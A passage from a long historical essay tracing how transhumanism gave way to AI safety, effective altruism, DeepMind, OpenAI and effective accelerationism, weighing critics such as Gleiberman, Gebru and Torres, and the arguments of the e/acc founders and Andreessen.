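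Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were each partly right. The first widely used language models were much closer to Karnofsky's tools than to the agents Yudkowsky had described, and researchers learned a great deal by experimenting on them. But within a few years developers were connecting the models to web browsers and computers so they could act on their own, because customers found that more useful. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents in a race for power. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. He didn't foresee that careful companies would build agents for ordinary commercial reasons.

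Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the Institute's scenario needed too many things to go a particular way. If AI improved gradually, the world might change so much that any theory written in advance would be useless, like an attempt to design Facebook before the internet existed. Good behaviour might also come with intelligence, because programmers judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they want. He gave odds of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would prove meaningless or unimportant. The Institute's researchers had argued elsewhere that several different routes could lead to superhuman AI, so the danger did not depend on any one of them. This supports the worry, but it doesn't show that mathematics done in 2012 would be useful by the time superhuman AI was close. Karnofsky was largely right about the mathematics and wrong about the distinction,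 since the leading AI companies now employ teams to work on it.

He was harsher about the organisation. He thought it had few impressive supporters, published little, and spent much of its time on things unconnected with AI. Its followers seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, but he saw no good evidence for this. In 2009 someone had also stolen $118,803 from it, 22% of that year's budget.

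Muehlhauser mostly agreed with this part. He had recently taken over the Institute, and recalled that when he telephoned its advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The move to research had already begun with the plan of August 2011, so Karnofsky didn't cause it, but dropping the Summit and the rationality courses dealt with one of his main complaints.

Some supporters argued that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Both Karnofsky and the Institute rejected this argument.

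In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind about how important the risks from advanced AI were. That year Open Philanthropy, a funder he ran that had grown out of GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. By April 2026 it had given MIRI $15.9 million, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, nearly ten times the Thiel Foundation's total of $1.6 million. Open Philanthropy also pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

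### Effective altruism

GiveWell belonged to a new movement whose members wanted to use evidence and arithmetic to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. They and their colleagues chose the name "effective altruism" in 2011.

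Effective altruism had personal links with transhumanism from the beginning. Ord had devised the reversal test with Bostrom and worked at his institute, which later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2011 the Singularity Institute planned to build relationships with what it called the "optimal philanthropy" community. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, more than a quarter of respondents called themselves effective altruists. In effective altruists' own survey the next year, LessWrong was one of the most common places where respondents had first heard of the movement.

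Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that this was deliberate and calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". On her account, transhumanists learned that open enthusiasm for technology put people off, so they presented the same aims first as humanitarian work and then as protection against catastrophe. They used the fight against global poverty to draw in donors who would later hear about superintelligence and space. She has some good evidence. In 2002 the Singularity Institute was already asking, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes a permanent failure to develop advanced technology.

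The charge of deliberate disguise is much weaker. Karnofsky and his co-founder came to charity from a hedge fund, and he told a LessWrong audience that the Institute's work was more likely to do harm than good. People who secretly share a group's aims don't usually criticise it that strongly in public. In 2015 GiveWell directed about $110 million to the charities it recommended, most of which fought malaria, parasites and poverty. Yudkowsky's turn to safety also changed more than his presentation, since it made him stop work on the thing he most wanted to build. The evidence does support the claim that effective altruism gave former transhumanists a better place to work, with richer donors, a method that outsiders respected and no need to talk about living for ever.

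### DeepMind

Other people used the same network to start building AI. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, had worked for Ben Goertzel at Webmind before writing a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. In 2009, at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer. They wanted to start a company to build general AI, and needed an investor who wouldn't mind that it had no product.

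The journalist Cade Metz describes what happened next in his book *Genius Makers* (2021) and in a 2023 *New York Times* article written with colleagues. Legg and Hassabis both arranged to speak at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, knowing that Thiel would hold a party for the speakers at his house. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis expected everyone else to ask Thiel for money, so he talked to him about chess and why the balance between the bishop and the knight makes it such a good game. Thiel invited them back the next day to explain their company. He and his venture fund invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investor.

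Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind, as did Elon Musk. Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco area looking for someone who could refute the Singularity Institute's arguments. He found nobody and became one of the institute's largest donors. Google acquired DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about $650 million.

A conference run by people who feared carelessly built AI had helped to launch one of the strongest efforts to build AI. Legg did not see a contradiction. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", but he had already warned Yudkowsky that solving safety first would probably mean losing the race. It is hard to say how much difference the Summit made. In 2010 very few investors would have listened to a plan for general intelligence, and most of those who would have were at that party, but money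 for AI became easy to find after neural networks won a major image-recognition contest in 2012.

### Extropians in cryptocurrency

A smaller group had gone into digital money, which had interested the Extropians since the early 1990s. Hal Finney wrote about private electronic cash in *Extropy* magazine in 1993, and a 1995 issue pictured an imaginary banknote with Friedrich Hayek's portrait. In 1996 Nick Szabo wrote in the magazine about "smart contracts", agreements that a computer program carries out. He later designed a currency called bit gold.

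Bitcoin closely resembles these proposals. An unknown person calling himself Satoshi Nakamoto released it in January 2009, and his paper cites Wei Dai's b-money. Finney was one of the first people to run the software, and Nakamoto sent him ten bitcoins in the first transaction between two people. Bitcoin's design also relies on hash trees, a method of checking data that Ralph Merkle invented in 1979. Merkle later worked on molecular nanotechnology with Drexler and served on Alcor's board.

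Most of these people were also cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, so the Extropians can't take sole credit for Bitcoin. But More and Bell had hoped for an order without anyone in charge, and Bitcoin was a working example that needed no laboratory or breakthrough in biology. Some of the money made in cryptocurrency went to MIRI. Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum has given it $5.4 million, more than three times as much as Thiel's foundation, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems, has given about $770,000.

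### Puerto Rico and OpenAI

Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark started the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with three other people. In early January 2015 they brought about 80 people to a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. They kept journalists out so researchers could speak freely.

Many of the guests had been arguing about the subject for years, including Vernor Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Bill Hibbard. Legg, Hassabis, Musk, Stuart Russell and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, also came. No company like Google had been represented at the Extropians' conferences. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published six months earlier, had given the two groups something to discuss.

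The open letter that followed on 11 January was mild and committed nobody to slowing down. It said that AI could bring great benefits and called for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". An attached list of research topics ranged from self-driving cars and employment law to the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Stephen Hawking and thousands of others signed. A stronger letter would have lost the support of many AI researchers. Musk gave $10 million, compared with the $100,000 Yudkowsky had hoped to begin with fifteen years earlier. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

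Musk also worried that Google, having bought DeepMind, would control the most powerful AI. On 11 December 2015 he, Sutskever, the investor Sam Altman and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Its backers, including Thiel, pledged $1 billion. The announcement discussed human-level AI and the damage it could do if built or used badly, but did not mention the Singularity or transhumanism.

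Altman had explained his reasoning in an email to Musk that May. The email became public years later in a lawsuit between them. Altman thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he wrote that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

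## Why organised transhumanism faded

When Altman, Musk and their partners announced OpenAI in December 2015, little remained of the organisations that had first campaigned for superhuman AI. George Dvorsky, who had left the board of Humanity+ in the 2010 split, later asked some old colleagues what had happened. He wrote in Gizmodo in August 2022 that the movement's "piercing roar" had sunk to background noise. Dvorsky still thought the goals worthwhile, although Mind Matters (2022), a website hostile to transhumanism, took the article to mean that his god was failing. He observed that few people now pursued those goals under the name of transhumanism.

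### What declined

The decline is clearest among the organisations. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and the World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members in 2007, shrank into today's small Humanity+. Its magazine, *H+*, stopped publishing separate issues and became a website. The Toronto Transhumanist Association, which Dvorsky co-founded, closed, as did Betterhumans, an online magazine where he was deputy editor.

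Nobody can say how many people left, because the association counted members who had never paid and Humanity+ doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure since. Some evidence suggests that the movement stopped attracting young people. More than half of the respondents to the Extropians' 2002 poll were under 30, while Hoyle (2024), in *Imagining Techno-Transcendence*, describes the people at the annual American conferences before the pandemic as mostly white, middle-aged men. This evidence is weak, because an email list is cheaper to join than a conference, and the pandemic kept Hoyle from attending the events she had planned to study. But it is what one would expect if the founders grew older and few people replaced them.

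There is even less evidence on publicity, and much of it comes from memory. Dvorsky recalls that transhumanist themes ran through his journalism in 2012 and appeared less each year after that. Counts of newspaper articles or internet searches that mention transhumanism would be of little help, because opponents use the word too. Joe Allen, for example, has been "transhumanism editor" of *War Room*, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon's programme, since 2021, and he campaigns against transhumanism.

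Publicity also seems to have peaked after the associations began to weaken. In February 2011, a year after the split at Humanity+, *Time* magazine ran the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Dvorsky remembers that cover as the moment he felt the movement had arrived.

In October 2014 the journalist and novelist Zoltan Istvan founded a Transhumanist Party in the United States and set out to run for president in 2016. He toured the country in the "Immortality Bus", an old motorhome made up to look like a coffin, and wanted the government to spend money on ending ageing instead of on wars. The campaign received a lot of press coverage, but his name did not appear on any state's ballot. Some established transhumanists disowned him, partly because nobody had chosen him to speak for them. Sympathisers started transhumanist parties in Britain and Germany at about the same time. Transhumanism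 could still get attention in 2015, but press coverage of one candidate is weak evidence of a movement behind him.

Interest in the movement's aims, meanwhile, grew. Bell and Taillandier write in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024) that transhumanism has "waxed and waned" over the past century, but that anti-ageing treatments, sentient machines and missions to Mars now get more money and public attention than ever. The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality* calls the Extropians' old agenda "more mainstream than ever", years after their institute closed.

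Hoyle rejects the usual description of transhumanism as a social movement. She studies it as a set of shared imaginings that people sustain through talk, technology and films, so what happened to a few associations matters little to her account. That is a reasonable way to study a culture, but it does not explain why people stopped joining the associations.

A good explanation of the decline has to account for transhumanist associations stalling between about 2006 and 2010, the name "transhumanism" losing its appeal some years later, and spending on the movement's goals rising throughout.

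### Ideas that became ordinary

Anders Sandberg told Dvorsky that people talk less about transhumanism because much of it has become normal. They live online through devices they carry everywhere, and they receive gene therapies and RNA vaccines. "We are living in a partially transhuman world," he said. Natasha Vita-More, who runs Humanity+, said that people now discuss cryonics and uploading without needing to mention transhumanism.

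This explains the loss of the word better than the loss of the organisations. Environmental groups gained members as concern for the environment became common, so a movement doesn't have to lose members when its ideas spread. And the transhumanist ideas that spread were mostly the mild ones. People can buy smartphones without wanting to live for a thousand years. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 69% of American adults said they would be worried about brain implants that help healthy people concentrate and process information. Sandberg himself conceded that deliberately aiming for a transhuman future "has not become mainstream".

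People may also have avoided the word "transhumanism" out of embarrassment. A doctor commenting on *requiem for a transhuman timeline*, a lament posted on LessWrong, sees medicine as applied transhumanism because doctors routinely override the human body's defaults, but expects most colleagues to find the term embarrassing. MIRI had a similar worry when it changed its name in 2013. If the label made others respect them less, people with careers to protect had reason to drop it even if they agreed with all the ideas behind it.

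### Technologies that did not arrive

Perhaps people got tired of waiting. If so, interest should have fallen as the promised dates passed, and fallen most in the fields that disappointed most.

Mitchell Porter, who has followed the movement for decades, wrote on the Progress Forum that the futurism of the 1990s centred on Eric Drexler and nanotechnology, and that a futurism centred on Eliezer Yudkowsky and AI eclipsed it in the 2010s. By then researchers had made little visible progress towards molecular assemblers, while neural networks had started to work.

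Missed dates don't explain as well why the general hope for a transhuman future faded, because most of its important dates were still ahead. Yudkowsky's 2010 date and Ray Kurzweil's 2009 dates had passed. But Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and Aubrey de Grey had given his treatments even odds of arriving by about 2031. *Time* put Kurzweil's Singularity date on its cover in 2011, despite his misses for 2009. Missed dates probably discouraged people who had been waiting since the 1980s, but a newcomer in 2011 had no particular reason to be disappointed.

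### Pessimism and distrust of technology

Sandberg also blamed world events. He said the War on Terror turned people's attention to immediate political conflicts, and then climate change, the rise of China and the 2008 financial crisis produced the pessimism of the 2010s. James Hughes similarly said that the prosperity of the 1990s and early 2000s had made the movement's optimism more plausible. Dvorsky added the scandals that turned people against technology companies and the governments that used their products, such as Edward Snowden's revelations about government spying, the misuse of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and racist policing software.

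The dates fit poorly with the idea that the September 2001 attacks, the Iraq war and the financial crisis caused the decline. The World Transhumanist Association doubled its active membership between 2004 and 2006, during the Iraq war, and Dvorsky himself became a transhumanist after the 2001 attacks had left him feeling lost. The Extropy Institute closed two years before the financial crisis. After the crisis, the Singularity Summit still drew hundreds of people, and Singularity University had far more applicants than places.

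Distrust of technology companies came later still. Snowden's revelations date from 2013 and the Cambridge Analytica scandal from 2018. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. This distrust may help explain why organised transhumanism didn't revive in the late 2010s, but the main associations had shrunk long before.

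At least one critic had expected public distrust to end the movement. *The Fall of Icarus*, a *New Atlantis* blog post from around 2011, lists seven developments that would make transhumanism irrelevant. People might turn against extreme changes to the body, extend their suspicion of genetically modified food to modified children, or worry more about fertility treatment. A cryonics company might collapse publicly. The fashion for brain research might pass, robot carers might fail in Japan, and countries might become less willing to extend rights to anyone new.

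The post correctly predicted that organised transhumanism would decline, but was mostly wrong about how. Fertility treatment and cosmetic surgery became more common, governments started large brain-research programmes in 2013, and the main cryonics organisations survived. Suspicion of modified children did persist. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, scientists around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The post's seven developments did not include the possibility that the movement's own members might find something more urgent to do.

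### Neglected consequences

The novelist PJ Manney, who served with Dvorsky on the board of Hughes's think tank, the IEET, told Dvorsky that transhumanists' failure to consider consequences and their "narcissistic demands" had always been the movement's downfall. Nigel Cameron, a long-standing opponent, said that transhumanists' naive way of describing enormous changes became less interesting once people faced real problems of privacy, automation and gene editing.

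Thinking about consequences seems to have helped groups mainly when they also had paid staff and a research problem to work on. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the AI safety organisations had both, and they did better than the rest. The World Transhumanist Association did not thrive, although it had written the danger of extinction into its founding declaration. Neither did Hughes's technoprogressives, who wanted governments to regulate enhancement for safety.

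Organised transhumanism may also have faded because hardly anyone outside the movement was ever interested. A commenter on *requiem for a transhuman timeline* argued that the human race "was never on board", since people have dreamed of longer life for millennia and no society has made curing ageing a major priority. Others replied that medieval alchemists had worked hard on it, and that average life expectancy at birth rose from 32 years in 1900 to 71 in 2021 without people adopting the philosophy. Both replies are compatible with the commenter's point, because people will take a longer life if ordinary medicine offers it, but few will join an association to demand one. Such an association depends on a small number of unusually committed people, so it can fade quickly if a few dozen of them leave.

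### Separate causes

Hughes told Dvorsky that when committed transhumanists tried to say what they wanted, they divided into different political, technological and religious camps. He thought it was too late for a single transhumanist movement and expected a family of movements with more specific identities. His examples included Mormon transhumanists, libertarians, technoprogressives, and people devoted to longevity, AI or connecting brains to machines.

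This explanation fits the dates much better than the financial crisis does. The Mormon Transhumanist Association started in 2006, LessWrong and the SENS Research Foundation in 2009, and the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010, just as the general associations stalled. It also fits where donors gave their money. Peter Thiel's large gifts went to research on ageing and AI, while the World Transhumanist Association couldn't pay its executive director. A donor could ask de Grey about results in mice, but it was much harder to say what a gift to transhumanism in general would buy.

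However, specialised groups don't necessarily cause a general one to decline. Alcor and the Foresight Institute were older than the Extropy Institute and had supplied it with members. Hughes's account also makes the decline sound like the movement maturing, which is a convenient view for a leader of the technoprogressives, an offshoot that stayed small.

### AI safety and the next generation

The offshoot that grew most was AI safety, together with its ally, effective altruism. Bell and Taillandier estimate that AI safety has received more than $300 million since 2015. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, three of the most capable people on the old Extropians' list, had moved to this work by 2006, and Bostrom left the Humanity+ board permanently in the 2010 split.

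Sandberg thinks this was the movement's main achievement. He described the transhumanist groups as "intellectual salons", where people came across important questions that they later worked on professionally. The groups lost their purpose as their best contributors moved into those jobs.

But few people are known to have made this move, and nobody tracked where the thousands of ordinary members went. LessWrong's growth can't have come mainly from them, because the average respondent to its 2012 survey was about 27, and so about 13 when Bostrom and David Pearce founded their association. LessWrong was recruiting young people who might have joined a transhumanist mailing list ten years earlier. That would leave the older groups with ageing members even if few resigned.

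Those who did move often kept their beliefs, but there seemed to be less they could do about them. *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, also on LessWrong, is by someone who has been a transhumanist since the late 1980s, took part in the online discussions of transhumanists and later of rationalists, and still wants to reverse ageing. But someone who expects a superintelligence soon has less reason to work on anything else. If it kills everyone, work on ageing will have been wasted, and if it turns out well, it will probably cure ageing faster than people could.

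One commenter on *requiem for a transhuman timeline*, who was raised in a family of cryonicists, used to sign people up for cryonics and saw how much lighter they felt afterwards. This commenter thinks talk of doom has made hope very hard to find, and misses "the promise of the stars". Another commenter, a doctor, puts the chance of catastrophe at about 20% but doesn't mourn the slower biological route, because a safe superintelligence would achieve the same things sooner.

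For many people this shift came too late to explain the decline. One participant in the same discussion says that the danger became obvious only in 2022. But Yudkowsky's circle had recognised it some fifteen years earlier, and that circle included many of the people who might otherwise have run a transhumanist association. The loss of leaders and recruits to more specific causes, above all AI safety, fits the sequence of events better than the other explanations do. It affected the associations quickly because they were already weak.

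### From boundless expansion to existential risk

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier has studied the same change through the movement's ideas. Her *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* compares libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman future. The libertarian vision is of revolutionary change, and the liberal one is of gradual improvement through the ethical use of enhancement. In the conservative vision, the first aim is to preserve intelligence and civilisation by preventing disasters that would end them.

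*"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, which takes its title from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, argues that posthuman futures rest on different ideas about who or what makes history: individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves, markets that organise scattered knowledge, or reasoning that adds up everyone's interests over the long term.

Her article with Duncan Bell shows why this mattered in practice. Max More's early politics needed no social institution except the market. Bostrom wanted states to coordinate to prevent extinction, because neither markets nor single countries have much reason to pay for everyone's safety. Bell and Taillandier conclude that his vision reproduces the present international order, which earlier transhumanists had hoped to remake.

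They don't offer this as an explanation of why the associations shrank, but it suggests one. People who expect the market to bring about the future they want can help by spreading enthusiasm, while people who think governments must prevent a disaster need to persuade officials and professors. An institute at Oxford is far more useful for that than a club with a mailing list. However, this explanation relies on what a few leading thinkers published, and ordinary members may have joined or left for quite different reasons.

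### The charge of strategy

Gleiberman, whose working paper for the University of Antwerp calls effective altruism a Trojan horse, thinks the change was a tactic. She draws on the media scholar Vincent Mosco's idea of "inoculation", which means admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. She argues that by warning about dangerous AI, transhumanists avoided being called naive optimists and kept attention on the technologies they wanted, and that discussing how to make superintelligence safe made its arrival seem more inevitable.

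Her best evidence of a strategy comes from 2002, when Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly shared, because this would win public support. She also shows that the goals survived. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2018 that never building human-level AI would be a tragedy comparable to AI wiping out humanity. Open Philanthropy has given about $8.3 million for Irina Conboy's research on reversing ageing and about $3 million to an MIT laboratory that maps brains.

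All of this is on record except the motive, which Gleiberman infers. Hughes gave his advice publicly, to the World Transhumanist Association, seven years before Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, and Gleiberman doesn't show that they were following it. Hughes also meant what he recommended, since he later spent years arguing with libertarians about health care. The grants show that a funder of AI safety also likes ambitious biology, and the funder has never hidden this.

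Another weakness of her argument is that almost nothing could count against it. Enthusiasm for AI would be promotion, and she counts warnings about it as promotion too. Yet some of the warnings led to demands that no company had any reason to welcome. By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite international halt to the development of advanced AI, with military force as a last resort against those who broke it, which is hard to explain as a tactic for getting superintelligence built.

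Her claim about effects is stronger. People who try to make a technology safe can speed it up, whether or not they intend to. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million with the stated aim of improving safety, and OpenAI's ChatGPT then set off a race among companies to build larger models.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, deny that transhumanism faded in any important sense. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe, which Ben Goertzel promoted in a 2010 manifesto. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most, or nearly so, in deciding what to do. *The TESCREAL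 Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, offers the idea as an explanation of how human-level AI became a dominant goal in the field.

In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace that goal to the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. They argue that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people are still widespread among those building advanced AI. They say that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid being held responsible.

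Parts of this are well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' mailing list a message that used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised publicly when it resurfaced in 2023. Bostrom and Yudkowsky each fit most of the seven labels, and the same few donors appear repeatedly.

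It is much less certain that these links amount to a single ideology. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share unusual assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, but compares this to Republicans and Democrats both believing in elections. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about a factual question, whether AI is likely to cause human extinction in the next few decades, and little about philosophy.

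The claim about origins is also incomplete. Computer scientists were trying to build machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s, decades before the first transhumanist organisation, and most of them had no connection with eugenics. Transhumanists did help to start DeepMind and to make the goal respectable among investors, so they are one of several sources of the present race to build such machines.

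Hughes and the neuroscience researcher Eli Sennesh replied from the left, calling the TESCREAL idea a conspiracy theory. They share some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's elite, but they argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which the acronym hides, and that condemning them all discourages the left from thinking about the future. They were still making this case in November 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*. At least one progressive wing clearly exists, since Hughes has led it for over twenty years. But "conspiracy theory" is too strong, because the overlaps in people and money are real and mostly public. Gebru and Torres go beyond the evidence when they treat these overlaps as proof of what hundreds of people want.

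Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on the history. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that they object to building a system whose uses are "undefined". Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device against the job it is supposed to do, but they can't test a machine meant to do everything this way, because it has no list of jobs to test against. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. Yudkowsky, for very different reasons, also thinks that nobody should be building general-purpose systems of this kind.

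## The case for speed returns, 2016–2026

Investors took the opposite view. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Over the next decade, companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and promised billions more in January 2023.

As the money grew, people began to argue again that technology should advance as fast as possible, mostly without calling themselves transhumanists. In 2019 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen called for "progress studies", a field that would find out why some societies advance faster than others. In April 2020 Marc Andreessen, a leading Silicon Valley investor who had helped write an early web browser, complained that America had stopped building things. A more extreme version of the argument started on Twitter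 in 2022.

### Effective accelerationism

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, an anonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022 and described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The name was a play on effective altruism, whose members e/acc supporters blamed for spreading fear of AI. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the reasoning behind e/acc in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

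*Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that his company, Extropic, had raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of chip for AI models. That is more than the $10 million Yudkowsky's Plan of 1999 had allowed for full teams of developers and writers.

Jezos and bayeslord started from the work of the physicist Jeremy England. Suppose that some matter changes in a way that releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*. A result in statistical physics compares how likely this change is with how likely its exact reverse is:

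*P*(forward)/*P*(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, so changes that release a lot of heat are rarely reversed. England suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, may therefore settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and releasing it as heat. He called this dissipative adaptation and thought it might help explain how life began.

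Jezos and bayeslord went much further. They wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. They saw evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of this process, with companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. People should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation to grow. (The Extropians had defined themselves against entropy. The two positions are compatible, because living things keep themselves in order by producing entropy elsewhere.)

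*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, identifies this principle as the core of the movement, but the equation doesn't support the principle. It compares a change with its reverse. It can't be used to determine which of two different futures is more likely, because that also depends on how easily each can come about. Most forests are not burning, for example, even though a burning forest releases heat far faster than a living one.

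Even if the universe did tend toward growth, that wouldn't make growth good. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe tends to recycle the nutrients in people's bodies.

Their argument against regulation doesn't need the physics. They held that society is too complex for officials to predict, that officials rely on crude models, and that a mistake or corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below it. They also cited a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In a simple form, if things grow at different fixed rates *f*, their average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of those rates:

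d*f̄*/d*t* = Var(*f*)

Suppose half of an industry grows at 10% a year and half at 2%. The average is 6% and the variance is 0.04², or 0.0016, so average growth rises by about 0.16 percentage points in a year as the faster companies become a larger share of the industry. If every company grew at 6%, the average wouldn't rise. Jezos and bayeslord concluded that regulators who reduce variety make civilisation less able to adapt.

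This is a good argument for letting people try things that fail harmlessly. But a company can grow quickly by selling something bad for its customers. The theorem also assumes that a failure removes only whatever failed. If one laboratory's mistake could kill everyone, more variety would mean more chances of such a mistake.

### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience on 16 October 2023, when he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,200 words. He argued that a healthy society needs growth and that technology is the only dependable source of growth. In his view, markets direct technology towards what people want, and markets and technology together form a "techno-capital machine" that can keep raising living standards for ever. He also believed that the world's population could easily reach 50 billion, and then grow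 further as people settle other planets (quoted in Jones 2023, *Fortune*).

Andreessen also named enemies, which were ideas rather than people. They included existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle.

Much of the manifesto is less radical than this list. The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in it and agreed with 84% of them, but not with accelerating AI regardless of the risk of extinction. The economist Noah Smith welcomed the manifesto in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* as the "extropian enthusiasm" people needed after the gloomy 2010s. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* called both effective altruism and e/acc a "thin philosophical veneer" over the technology industry's usual impulses.

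That criticism is partly justified in Andreessen's case, since his firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if governments slowed them down. His financial interest is a reason to check his arguments, but the Extropians had already made many of them when they had no money to invest.

### Descent and likeness

Some of the influence of earlier thinkers is documented. Jezos and bayeslord credited Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen named Land, Ray Kurzweil, Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints", and he wanted deliberate acceleration to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

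The link to Max More is mostly resemblance. Andreessen attacked the precautionary principle, as More had in 2004, but neither he nor the e/acc founders credited More. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration calls Land's accelerationism a "nihilist version" of Extropianism, but Land's group drew mainly on French philosophy. The name "Extropic" probably refers to extropy. Old Extropians recognised the resemblance, and Giulio Prisco, who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, endorsed the new movement in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

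The e/acc founders' view of inevitability is closest to Kurzweil's. As Fisher and Severini describe, he extended his law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence fills the universe, and he called the Singularity our "destiny". Jezos and bayeslord told nearly the same story, with free energy in place of order. Yet they and Andreessen were writing because they feared that regulators could hold progress back, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that progress is inevitable. Yudkowsky made a more careful claim in 2000, that either a superweapon or a superintelligence would eventually arrive and that people could affect which came first.

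The argument that delay causes deaths has hardly changed. Yudkowsky had counted 150,000 deaths a day, and More had called ageing and death a "serial extinction". Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that preventing an AI that could have saved someone "is a form of murder". According to Fortune (2023), Verdon and his allies think the only ethical course is to advance technology, almost regardless of the consequences.

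The deaths from delay are real, but whether they justify haste depends on the chance that haste will kill people too. Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper weighs the two risks together. Andreessen could leave out the risk of haste because he had dismissed it in a June 2023 essay, calling the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error". He therefore wants speed, as the Singularitarians did, but not for their reason. Yudkowsky was in a hurry in 1999 because he thought new technology could easily kill everyone.

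Distrust of the state has changed more. The Extropians thought taxation was extortion. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes them accusing America's drug regulator of "safety fascism" and planning an offshore settlement. Andreessen shares their dislike of regulators and their admiration for Friedrich Hayek. But he also wants America and its allies to be strong, and he tried to win over the government rather than leave it, endorsing Donald Trump for president in 2024.

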